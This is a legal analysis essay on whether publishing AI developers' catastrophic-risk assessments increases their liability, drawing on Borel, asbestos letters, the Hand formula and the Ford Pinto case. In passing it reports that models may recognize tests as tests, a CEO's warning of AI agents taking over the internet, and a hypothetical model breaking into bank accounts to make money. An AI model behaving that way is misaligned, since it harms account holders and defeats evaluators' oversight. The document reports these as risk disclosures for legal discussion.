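# Legal exposure from publishing AI developers' catastrophic-risk assessments

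## What AI developers publish about catastrophic risk, and the legal claims it can feed

Companies that build the most capable AI systems regularly publish assessments of how those systems could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning mass death or very large damage, and describe what they are doing to prevent one. Suppose a company writes that its AI model might help someone make a weapon capable of killing thousands of people, and sells access to the model anyway. If someone makes and uses that weapon, the survivors could sue and show the jury the company's assessment. The legal question is whether the company would be worse off than a competitor that knew just as much and published nothing.

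The answer depends partly on which document the words came from, and more on what the plaintiff has to prove.

### The documents

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on the severe risks it tests for and the safeguards it promises at each level of danger. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, has two. It describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond what regulators require. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic promises to add safeguards when a model reaches certain thresholds. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, is meant to satisfy regulators,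 including those in California, where a statute now requires large developers to publish such a document. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks.

Developers publish a system card with a model to report its safety test results and known risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with tighter and looser safeguards. In it, the company judged that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", chemical or biological. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general release with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

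Risk reports cover a developer's models more broadly. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, explaining whether it will keep developing and deploying its models in light of the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, consists largely of numbered claims in graded wording. It rates severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic also lists limitations, including that its models may recognize tests as tests more often than it believes. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also disclosed, more concretely, that its bioweapons classifiers (the filters that catch dangerous requests) had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

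Outsiders sometimes comment on these assessments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to non-public data when it examined the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

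Executives discuss the same dangers in essays, interviews and testimony to legislators, often in looser terms. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Before selling shares to the public, a company must also publish a prospectus that lists "risk factors" for investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus includes the possibility that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

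### Warnings and assurances

Most of these documents contain both warnings that something bad could happen and assurances that the company has done something about it, or will. The law treats the two differently. A warning can prove knowledge, because a company cannot plausibly deny knowing about a danger it has described in print, while an assurance can prove deception if it is false.

Findings about risk and statements about safeguards often appear together. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic's finding that the model could help make a known weapon comes just before its statement about biological safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, issued three weeks later, pairs them in the same way. Launch announcements tend to emphasize assurances. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) told customers that "strong" safeguards against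 misuse allowed the company to offer Fable 5.2 to all users.

The word "strong" is a poor basis for a lawsuit, because courts tend to dismiss vague praise as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable buyer takes for a statement of fact. A claim that a particular filter runs on every conversation would be much easier to challenge, since a plaintiff could use the company's own logs to show that it was false. Promises about the future are harder to classify because they depend on the developer's intent. If the developer never meant to add the safeguards it promised, the promise was deceptive from the start. If it meant to and later changed its mind, a plaintiff has a weaker case, although continuing to advertise the old promise would create a new legal problem.

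A statement such as "the risk is low" is both an estimate and an assurance. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. A plaintiff might call the new rating a warning and the old one a broken assurance. But the old rating was deceptive only if Anthropic did not honestly believe it or omitted facts needed to keep it from being misleading. A warning can also mislead, for example when a company writes that a safeguard "could" fail but knows that it already has.

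### The claims

An AI catastrophe could lead to lawsuits under existing law. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide for developers and policymakers, covers negligence, products liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and public nuisance. These are all part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which judges develop state by state. Claims of consumer deception and securities fraud rest mainly on statutes.

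Negligence is failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and so causing it. The plaintiff must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and an injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. A company breaches the duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would have taken, given how likely and how serious the harm was and what prevention would have cost. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that it was the general kind of harm a reasonable company would have anticipated.

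Foreseeability matters most when a criminal misuses the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that the modern tendency is for the criminal's act to cut off the developer's liability only if the developer could not have foreseen it. They expect developers' own acknowledgments of possible misuse to help show that the misuse was foreseeable. They also call foreseeability a pliable concept and note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse.

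A company can be liable for harm from a few activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, even if it wasn't careless. Courts deciding whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous" consider how large the risk is and how far reasonable care can reduce it, and a developer's published assessments bear on both. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, though courts are slow to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities.

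A design defect claim concerns the product more than the care its maker took. The plaintiff must prove that the design was defective and that the defect caused an injury. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the main dispute is usually whether the maker could have used a safer alternative. Published descriptions of safeguards can help prove that one was available. If a developer has described a working filter and a plaintiff is harmed through a version without it, the developer will struggle to argue that no such filter was feasible. These tests apply only if the court accepts that an AI model is a "product". In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that software most commonly seemed not to count as one unless it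 formed part of a physical object. Injury suits over chatbots have since reopened the question.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the maker knew or should have known of a danger, that ordinary users would not have recognized it, that the maker gave no adequate warning, and that the omission caused the injury. "Should have known" refers to constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a company regardless of what its staff actually knew; a leading authority is the asbestos case *Borel v. Fibreboard*. A published warning can directly help the defendant against such a claim, but how much it would help is doubtful. The Fable 5.1 system card is over 200 pages long, and a court might well find that a passage in such a document does not warn an ordinary customer. Even a clear warning to customers would be of no use to someone who breathes in a pathogen that a stranger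 made with a model's help.

Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as public health or safety. The plaintiff must prove the interference and the defendant's part in causing it. In suits over hazardous products, California courts have looked for proof that the company promoted the product while knowing of the hazard. A dated, public warning from the company would help show what it knew at the time.

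Consumer deception claims concern a developer's assurances rather than its warnings. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A statement is "fraudulent" under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive them. A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice, though the price of a subscription might be enough. No physical injury is required, so a false assurance can lead to a lawsuit before any model has hurt anyone. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive practices nationally.

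Securities fraud means deceiving investors. Under the main federal rule, a private plaintiff must prove that a statement was false or misleading about something that would matter to a reasonable investor, that the defendant intended to deceive or was reckless, that the plaintiff relied on the statement in buying or selling, and that the deception caused a financial loss. The rule covers shares in both private and listed companies. A separate provision applies to the registration statement, including the prospectus, that a company files before a public offering. Buyers who sue the company over a material error in that statement do not have to prove intent.

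| Claim | Who can bring it | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | People whom the breach injured; families of those it killed | Compensation; punitive damages for the worst conduct; occasionally an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) |
| Design defect, failure to warn | Injured users and, in most states, injured bystanders | Much the same as for negligence |
| Public nuisance | States, counties and cities; private plaintiffs only if their injury differs in kind from the general public's | An order to end the nuisance, or to pay for ending it; sometimes damages |
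| Consumer deception under the UCL | The state attorney general and certain local prosecutors; private plaintiffs who lost money or property | An injunction; repayment; civil penalties in government suits |
| Securities fraud | Investors who bought or sold; the Securities and Exchange Commission | Damages for investors; penalties, surrender of profits and injunctions in the Commission's suits |

Punitive damages are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, and they depend heavily on what a company knew. In California, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can consist of despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must also link the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent, which is fairly easy when the chief executive has signed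 an essay about the risk.

### Admissions

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. The rule does not exclude a party's own statements when an opponent offers them. Courts admit these as admissions, on the reasoning that a company does not need to cross-examine itself and can send a witness to explain what it said. The statement need not have been damaging, or even have seemed important, when the company made it.

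In federal court, the rule also covers what employees say about matters within the scope of their jobs while they work for the company. California's rule for employees is narrower and depends on whether the company authorized the person to speak for it. A system card or prospectus should be admissible under either rule, but an engineer's personal post about a safety test might be admissible only in federal court.

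The doubts about the early warning threshold come from an outside reviewer, METR, so a plaintiff could not offer them as Anthropic's admission unless Anthropic had adopted them. The plaintiff could still use them to show that Anthropic had notice of the problem from the day it received them, because notice does not depend on whether the reviewers were right.

Such admissions do not bind the company, which may contradict them, put them in context or show that it later learned they were wrong. A judge can also exclude an admission if its risk of prejudicing a jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In a suit over an emptied bank account, that estimate would be a good candidate for exclusion.

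### What knowledge leaves unproved

Even a clear admission of knowledge establishes only part of a negligence claim. Carmakers know that their cars will kill people, but that knowledge alone does not make selling cars negligent. To prove breach, the plaintiff has to identify something that a reasonable developer would have done and this one did not. The same documents can help the defendant here, because a detailed record of tests and precautions is evidence of care. They can also give the plaintiff a standard to judge the developer by, if they describe what the company considers best practice. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A disclosed 11-month gap in a filter is therefore much more useful to a plaintiff than any estimate of the odds of human extinction.

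Causation may be even harder to prove. A victim of computer crime may never find out that the criminal used AI, let alone whose. In a weapons case, the plaintiff would have to show that the attacker used this developer's model, that its help made a difference beyond what textbooks or a rival's model would have provided, and that the missing precaution would have stopped the attack. Anthropic's statement that a model could help someone make a known weapon is evidence of what the model can do, but not evidence that anyone used it that way.

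Negligence law also generally requires actual harm, and exposure to a risk that never materialized is usually not enough. The 133 million unfiltered exchanges would support a damages claim only if a plaintiff could trace an injury to one of them. Suits for an injunction or for consumer deception can start before such an injury occurs, which is one reason they matter so much for risks that remain hypothetical.

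Few of these points would reach a verdict because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment. A published sentence that could not win a case by itself may still raise the cost of settling it.

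## Borel v. Fibreboard: what "knew or should have known" requires

In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a Texas insulation worker sued asbestos manufacturers, who argued in the early 1970s that they had not known about the dangers of their products, and lost. Lawyers still cite the case for how much the law expects a manufacturer to find out. An AI developer that publishes nothing about the dangers of its models might hope to use the same defense.

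### The insulation worker

Clarence Borel started installing industrial insulation in 1936 and worked with asbestos for 33 years. At the end of a day he blew the dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but the insulators told one another that it dissolved in the lungs. In January 1969 doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease. A year later surgeons removed his right lung because of mesothelioma, an asbestos-related cancer. He died before the trial, and his widow took his place as plaintiff.

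Borel had sued 11 manufacturers for failing to warn him. Four settled, the trial judge dismissed the case against a fifth, and six went before the jury. None had ever warned insulation workers about the dust. They argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968, and that Borel must have fallen ill well before then.

The manufacturers had some support from a 1945 study of insulation workers in Navy shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes longer than that to appear. The researchers had also cautioned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced many more cases, and the judges counted that caution against the manufacturers. If a developer relied on a reassuring safety evaluation, the evaluation's stated limitations would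 count against it in the same way. One such limitation is Anthropic's remark that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld a jury verdict that put total damages at $79,436.24. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. Because an expert keeps up with the science, manufacturers are presumed to know what it has established. Doctors had accepted since the mid-1930s that asbestos dust caused asbestosis, and one of the defendants' expert witnesses agreed that this had been common knowledge.

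The Fifth Circuit also held that a manufacturer must test its product rather than wait for others to report a danger, and that its research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved". None of the six manufacturers had ever tested how its insulation affected the workers who installed it, or checked whether the dust exceeded the limits that a body of industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947.

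The verdict rested on strict liability, but the court explained that the standard in a failure-to-warn case is essentially the same as in negligence, because a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers it could reasonably foresee.

*Borel* applied Texas law. California's rule comes from another asbestos case, the Supreme Court of California's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). In California, a plaintiff claiming strict liability for failure to warn must prove that the risk was "known or knowable" in light of the best generally recognized science when the company sold the product. The company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have known of the risk, but not by showing that it acted reasonably. For example, a manufacturer whose own tests contradicted the rest of the scientific community might reasonably have decided not to warn. That could defeat a negligence claim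 but not a strict liability claim.

If courts apply these rules to AI models, a developer that publishes no risk assessment will be presumed to have read its competitors' system cards. Once one company reports that its model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, a rival with a similarly capable model can hardly call the danger unforeseeable. Under the duty to test, a developer that doesn't know whether its own model has a dangerous ability that others have found in theirs is supposed to check. That duty addresses the objection that models differ from one another, while asbestos is much the same mineral whoever sells it.

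A developer that has not published its view of a risk has a better argument where the science is unsettled. By the mid-1930s doctors no longer disputed that asbestosis existed, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether a model could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Under the *Anderson* rule, a developer could argue that such a risk was not part of generally recognized science. That would be much harder to argue if the developer had published its own belief in the risk, even though belief is not the same as knowledge. Publication therefore probably adds more exposure for contested risks than for well-documented ones.

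### The Sumner Simpson letters

The *Borel* jury found four of the six manufacturers negligent but none grossly negligent. A finding of gross negligence could have allowed punitive damages. Later suits were still not easy to win. According to Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), a Reuters investigation, defense lawyers in the 1970s kept persuading juries that the companies had only recently learned of the danger. Ron Motley, a South Carolina lawyer, was losing cases to that argument.

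In 1978 Motley found an evidence log in a Newark court file that led him to a carton of papers that had belonged to Sumner Simpson, a former president of the asbestos manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan. In 1935 Simpson had written to Vandiver Brown, the secretary of Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Brown agreed that "our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity." Claims Journal reports that workers won more lawsuits after the letters came out, and that trust funds set up by the companies have paid victims more than $30 billion.

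The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1986) shows how plaintiffs could use the letters at trial. James Fischer had worked with asbestos between 1938 and 1945. The jury awarded him and his wife $91,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, of which Johns-Manville owed $240,000. The Fischers could get compensation without proving what the company knew, because New Jersey courts presumed knowledge in strict liability cases over asbestos. To get punitive damages, however, they had to prove what it actually knew and did.

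The Supreme Court of New Jersey quoted a lower court's view that the letters were "perhaps most damning of all", but there was plenty of other proof that Johns-Manville knew about the hazard. The company admitted in written answers that it had known by the early 1930s that asbestos could make heavily exposed workers ill. The minutes of a 1933 meeting with Raybestos recorded a decision to continue "our past policy of keeping this matter confidential". Johns-Manville also belonged to a research foundation that sent members summaries of 11 articles on the hazard between 1936 and 1941.

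Johns-Manville was also a defendant in *Borel*, where the jury did not find it grossly negligent. The comparison is imperfect because the cases came from different states and the Fischers had much more evidence than the letters. Constructive knowledge was enough to make the company pay compensation, and the two cases suggest that documents proving actual knowledge helped to make it pay several times as much.

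The letters were so damaging because they showed that the executives knew of the hazard and chose to keep it quiet. A published risk assessment proves knowledge at least as well, but it is poor evidence of concealment. A developer could still face punitive damages if it described a danger in public and then recklessly ignored it. But a developer that tests its model, finds a serious danger and hides the result is in Johns-Manville's position.

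A published assessment helps a plaintiff mainly because it is easy to use as evidence of what the developer knew. Borel's lawyers needed medical experts to reconstruct what the scientific literature had said decades earlier. Other plaintiffs have had to argue over whether a company ever saw a particular document. In *In Re Southern & Eastern District Asbestos Litigation* (1990), plaintiffs offered a federal judge in New York papers to show that two companies had ignored warnings. Some came from the companies' own files, but for the others, the plaintiffs had only circumstances suggesting that the companies had received them. Plaintiffs would not have to argue that a developer had seen a system card published under its own name.

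### How far a general warning reaches

Harm can be foreseeable even if a company didn't anticipate the exact sequence of events, because foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a model that breaks into people's bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. They think this possibility was at least arguably foreseeable, even though neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted it.

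Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly the court describes it. Developers have warned about theft by AI systems that hack computers, but almost any harm would look unforeseeable if the description included the bank, the password and the user's exact request. A frontier safety framework helps the plaintiff here because it sorts harms into broad categories, such as biological weapons, and a judge may well adopt the developer's own category.

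Developers may also argue that nobody can predict what an autonomous system will do. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that the independence of AI systems can shield the people behind them by obscuring foreseeability and intent, and they cite a line of legal scholarship on the problem. I expect the unpredictability argument to be weaker for a company that has itself warned of unpredictable behavior.

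The plaintiff must still identify a precaution the defendant failed to take, and some warnings make that easy. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) discusses the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack near his neighbor's land. The neighbor repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but the man said he would chance it. Anyone who heard that warning would know to take down the haystack.

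"AI could cause a catastrophe" is a much less useful warning in this sense. The only precaution it suggests is not building or selling the model, and a court would have to weigh that against everything the model is good for. Even in *Borel*, the Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos insulation might be useful enough to justify selling it with a proper warning. A finding that a model can help with a known biological weapon is more specific and suggests filters on biology questions. Anthropic's disclosure that such filters had been off for some contractor traffic identifies exactly which precaution was missing.

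General warnings do not protect the developer much either. The Supreme Court of California remarked in *Anderson* that if any warning were enough to prevent liability, manufacturers could escape with "overly broad, and thus practically useless, warnings." Under *Borel*, a warning must also be reasonably calculated to reach the people at risk. Warning the contractors who bought the insulation would not automatically have been enough, because it was the workers who breathed the dust.

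If a criminal used the model, a court might also shield the developer, as some courts have shielded gun manufacturers. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts would let juries decide whether the developer took adequate care against misuse. But they note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability seems unfair to them. A victim of a catastrophe could therefore lose even after proving that the developer had predicted it in writing.

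*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should remain responsible for misuse, as it says nuclear operators do when poor security lets a third party cause harm. The analogy is a reasonable argument for legislators, but it would carry less weight in court because nuclear operators work under a special liability statute and AI developers do not.

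### The Hand formula

Whether a missing precaution was careless depends on what it would have cost and what it would have achieved. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. With B as the burden of the precaution, P as the probability of the harm and L as the size of the loss, leaving out the precaution is careless if

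B < P × L.

Juries rarely hear the formula. Judges normally instruct them to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the formula is one way to explain that standard. It is useful here because it shows which numbers a published risk assessment includes and which it leaves out.

Suppose a developer publishes an estimate that its model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion harm in the coming year. The developer considers an extra safeguard costing $5 million for the year and decides against it. Then the harm happens. The plaintiff's lawyer multiplies 0.1% by $10 billion, gets $10 million, and tells the jury that the developer refused to spend $5 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm.

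That calculation is correct only if the safeguard would have removed the whole risk, and few safeguards do. P has to be the amount by which the safeguard would have reduced the probability of harm. The developer's estimate presumably describes the risk with its existing safeguards in place, so P is the part of that estimate that the additional safeguard would have removed.

| Risk with the extra safeguard | Reduction in risk | Expected harm avoided | Was it careless to skip a $5 million safeguard? |
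|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 0.02 percentage points | $2 million | No |
| 0.05% | 0.05 percentage points | $5 million | Break-even |
| 0.02% | 0.08 percentage points | $8 million | Yes |

In this example the safeguard is worth its price only if it removes more than half of the remaining risk. The published 0.1% does not show whether it would have. The plaintiff needs evidence about the safeguard itself, such as test results showing how many dangerous requests it blocks, and perhaps an expert to estimate how many attacks that would prevent. The $5 million is also open to dispute, because a filter that refuses legitimate biology questions imposes a burden beyond the computing power it uses, and a developer is entitled to count that burden.

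Suppose a second developer has the same model with the same risk and skips the same safeguard, which would have cut the risk to 0.02%, but publishes no estimate. The second developer is exactly as careless as the first, because the formula depends on what a reasonable developer would have estimated, not on what this one wrote down.

The second developer might have a better chance of winning, though. The plaintiff's expert would say the risk was 0.1%, but the developer's expert might say it was 0.01%. At 0.01%, even a perfect safeguard would avoid only $1 million of expected harm, and skipping it would be reasonable. The first developer could hire the same expert, but it would have to explain why it had told the public that the risk was ten times as high. Publication would have settled that dispute in the plaintiff's favor. But if the first developer had tested its model carefully and published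 0.01%, that estimate would be more persuasive than one an expert produced for the trial.

A silent developer that never estimated the risk may instead be faulted for failing to test. Testing is itself a precaution with a cost, and under *Borel* the company had to test as much as the danger called for. If a $1 million evaluation would have revealed the need for the safeguard, the plaintiff can argue that skipping the evaluation was careless.

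Real assessments rarely give a plaintiff a number as precise as 0.1%. Anthropic's August risk report used phrases such as "very unlikely", and experts would have to argue about what they meant. A company that published precise figures would also have to worry about how jurors would react to a written calculation that weighs lives against costs, like Ford's for the Pinto.

Warnings cost very little, so even a small risk can require one. In *Borel* the Fifth Circuit relied on an earlier case in which a polio vaccine gave the disease to about one recipient in a million. The manufacturer called that risk too small to mention, but the court in that case disagreed, because the risk was of death or serious disability and patients were entitled to decide whether to take it. So a developer can't safely assume that a small probability excuses it from warning its users.

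For the largest losses, the formula stops describing a company's incentives, because the law counts the full loss but a company can pay only what it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that damages therefore cannot give a developer a financial reason to guard against harms beyond its total worth. A developer worth $2 billion could lose no more in a $100 billion catastrophe than in a $10 billion one.

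### Custom and promises

Juries also judge a company's care by comparing it with what others in the industry do. If most frontier developers publish that they filter biology questions, a plaintiff can use those publications against a developer that doesn't filter them, as evidence that such filters are feasible, affordable and considered normal in the industry. The developer cannot avoid that comparison by keeping quiet about its own practices.

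A company also cannot excuse its carelessness by showing that others in its industry were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed the weather reports and lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs at the time had no radio, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. Kierans and colleagues use the case to argue that "reasonable practice" overrides common practice. They conclude that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, can already carry legal weight without a statute.

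A company's own policy is weaker evidence of reasonable care than an industry-wide practice. American courts generally admit a company's violation of its own safety rules as evidence of what care required, but the rules do not become the legal standard. A company may promise more than reasonable care demands, and making every such promise binding in negligence would give companies a reason to promise less. If a developer's framework calls for two independent filters and the developer runs only one, the plaintiff can tell the jury, but must still show that a reasonable developer would have run the second.

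In practice, the distinction may not help the developer much. If Anthropic departed from its Responsible Scaling Policy and someone got hurt, its lawyers would correctly say that the policy describes best practice, which is more than the law requires. But the jurors would also have heard that the company's own experts thought the precaution was worth taking.

If a developer improves its safeguards after an accident, the rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using the improvement to prove that the developer had been negligent. A court may admit it for other purposes, such as rebutting the developer's claim that nothing better was feasible. The rule doesn't cover a safeguard that the developer had described before the injury but left out.

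Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation lowers liability for responsible developers. Their best evidence is a nuclear industry study, drawing on judges, attorneys and insurers, which concluded that documenting good governance could significantly reduce an operator's legal exposure and make the operator easier to insure. They also point to aviation, where regulators require extensive records of how manufacturers develop and check their software. RAND's guide warns that developers who fall short of industry-leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure.

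I find this convincing for precautions a developer actually takes, since a company without dated records has to rely on its employees' memories. But the nuclear evidence is only suggestive, because it covers what professionals expect rather than how cases came out, and it comes from a heavily regulated industry whose liability for accidents Congress has capped.

Voluntary standards can also work against developers, because each promise gives plaintiffs another commitment to measure them against. This poses little risk to a developer that keeps its promises. But a developer that writes an ambitious framework and then fails to follow it could be worse off than if it had promised only what it was sure to do. Even if it had promised less, it would still be judged by the precautions a reasonable developer would have taken.

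A developer could keep careful internal records without publishing them, then produce them at trial to prove that it took care. If it could choose which records the jury saw, keeping them private would clearly be better for it than publishing. Whether it can choose depends on what the plaintiff can force it to hand over.

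## The Ford Pinto memo: what a written cost-benefit analysis did in court

The Pinto, a small car that Ford sold in the 1970s, is the standard example of what can happen to a company that writes down a calculation about deaths. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford without seeing the calculation that is usually said to have prompted the award. In the usual account, Ford worked out that burn deaths would cost it less than an $11 repair, but the calculation concerned a different kind of accident.

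### Grimshaw v. Ford

In May 1972 Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway, with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw as her passenger, when the car stalled in the middle lane. A Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The impact drove the Pinto's fuel tank forward into the rear axle housing, where a flange or a bolt punctured it, and the car caught fire. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw lost parts of several fingers and of his left ear, and needed many operations.

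Justice Tamura's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), for the California Court of Appeal, sets out what Ford knew. Appeals courts read the evidence in favor of the side that won at trial, so the opinion gives the plaintiffs' version wherever the two sides disagreed. Ford had crashed several prototypes and two production Pintos. In one test, a barrier moving at 21 miles per hour pushed the tank forward and punctured it. In another test at the same speed, the filler neck tore away and a bolt head punctured the tank. Vehicles with the tank above the rear axle passed at 31 miles per hour.

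For $15.30 a car, Ford could have given the Pinto a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space. These changes would have kept the tank safe if a car the size of the Galaxie hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour, a range that includes the speed of the crash that killed Gray. Putting the tank above the axle behind a protective barrier would have cost $9.95 a car.

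The trial judge singled out exhibit 125 from the documents the jury did see. Ford engineers had presented this report to executives in April 1971, six months before the company built Gray's car. Ford expected a federal standard on fuel leaks. The engineers estimated that a protective "flak suit" or a bladder for the tank would cost $4 to $8 a car, and recommended delaying either one from 1974 to 1976. Tamura puts the saving at $20.9 million, although a footnote quoting the report gives $10.9 million.

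The main witness was Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run crash testing. Copp testified that top management knew the tank was vulnerable and could be fixed at little cost, but went ahead anyway to save money. He told the jury that Ford had forced him into early retirement for speaking out about safety, while Ford attributed his retirement to absences and poor work. The Court of Appeal held that the jury could treat his removal as evidence of malice because it showed management's attitude toward safety. An AI developer that published candid risk assessments but pushed out a researcher for criticizing its safeguards could face the same kind of evidence.

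The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation, after deductions for money he had received from others, and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge considered the punitive award excessive and gave him a choice between reducing it to $3.5 million and having a new trial. Grimshaw accepted the reduction. Some accounts wrongly describe it as a negotiated deal, as the appellate law firm Horvitz & Levy has pointed out. Both sides appealed, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award.

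### The calculation the jury never saw

The famous numbers come from an internal Ford memorandum on fuel leaks and fires, in which Ford's analysts compared the cost of a design change with the value of the harm it would prevent. Mother Jones printed them in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), the year before the verdict.

| | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
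| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

On these figures the change would have cost nearly three times what it was worth. The $200,000 came from a federal estimate of what a death costs society. A teaching handout from AGSM, an Australian business school, lists some of the components, including $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering and $900 for the funeral.

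In 1991 Gary Schwartz, a UCLA law professor, corrected the story in a Rutgers Law Review article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. According to a summary by Overlawyered, a blog that campaigns against what it sees as excessive litigation, Schwartz found that Ford prepared the memo for federal regulators and used a value for a life that the regulators had set out. He also found that the memo dealt with rollovers in American cars in general, not rear-end collisions, and did not mention what Ford might have to pay victims in court.

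The blog is partisan, but the numbers in Mother Jones support its main points. The heading above those numbers refers to the "static rollover test", in which technicians slowly rotate a crashed car and measure how much fuel leaks out. The 12.5 million vehicles were all the cars and light trucks sold in the United States in a year, many times Ford's annual Pinto sales.

The memo's result depends heavily on the value it assigns to a life, a weakness that the myth obscures. If the other numbers stay the same, the design change breaks even at about $690,000 per death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) argues that companies and regulators have priced lives too low, and recommends about $9 million per life, based on how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Adjusted for four decades of inflation, that figure is still more than twice the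 break-even value, so a company that used it would have made the change.

The trial judge in *Grimshaw* kept the memo out of evidence. Even with Schwartz's correction, though, cost-benefit analysis may still have contributed to the verdict. The judge let Copp testify that Ford balanced, in Tamura's words, "life and limb against corporate savings and profits", and Grimshaw's lawyer told the jury there was plenty of documentation for this. When Tamura explained why the evidence supported a finding of malice, he mentioned the cost-benefit analysis alongside the crash tests and the cheap remedies.

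The crash tests in *Grimshaw* proved that Ford knew about the defect, and exhibit 125 supported the claim that it had put off a remedy to save money. The plaintiffs would have had both pieces of evidence even if nobody at Ford had ever put a dollar value on a life, so Overlawyered overstates the point when it claims that they won punitive damages because Ford performed a calculation at all. *Grimshaw* is good authority for punishing a company that learns of a serious defect from its own tests and declines to spend a few dollars fixing it, but weak authority for punishing one merely because it estimated a risk.

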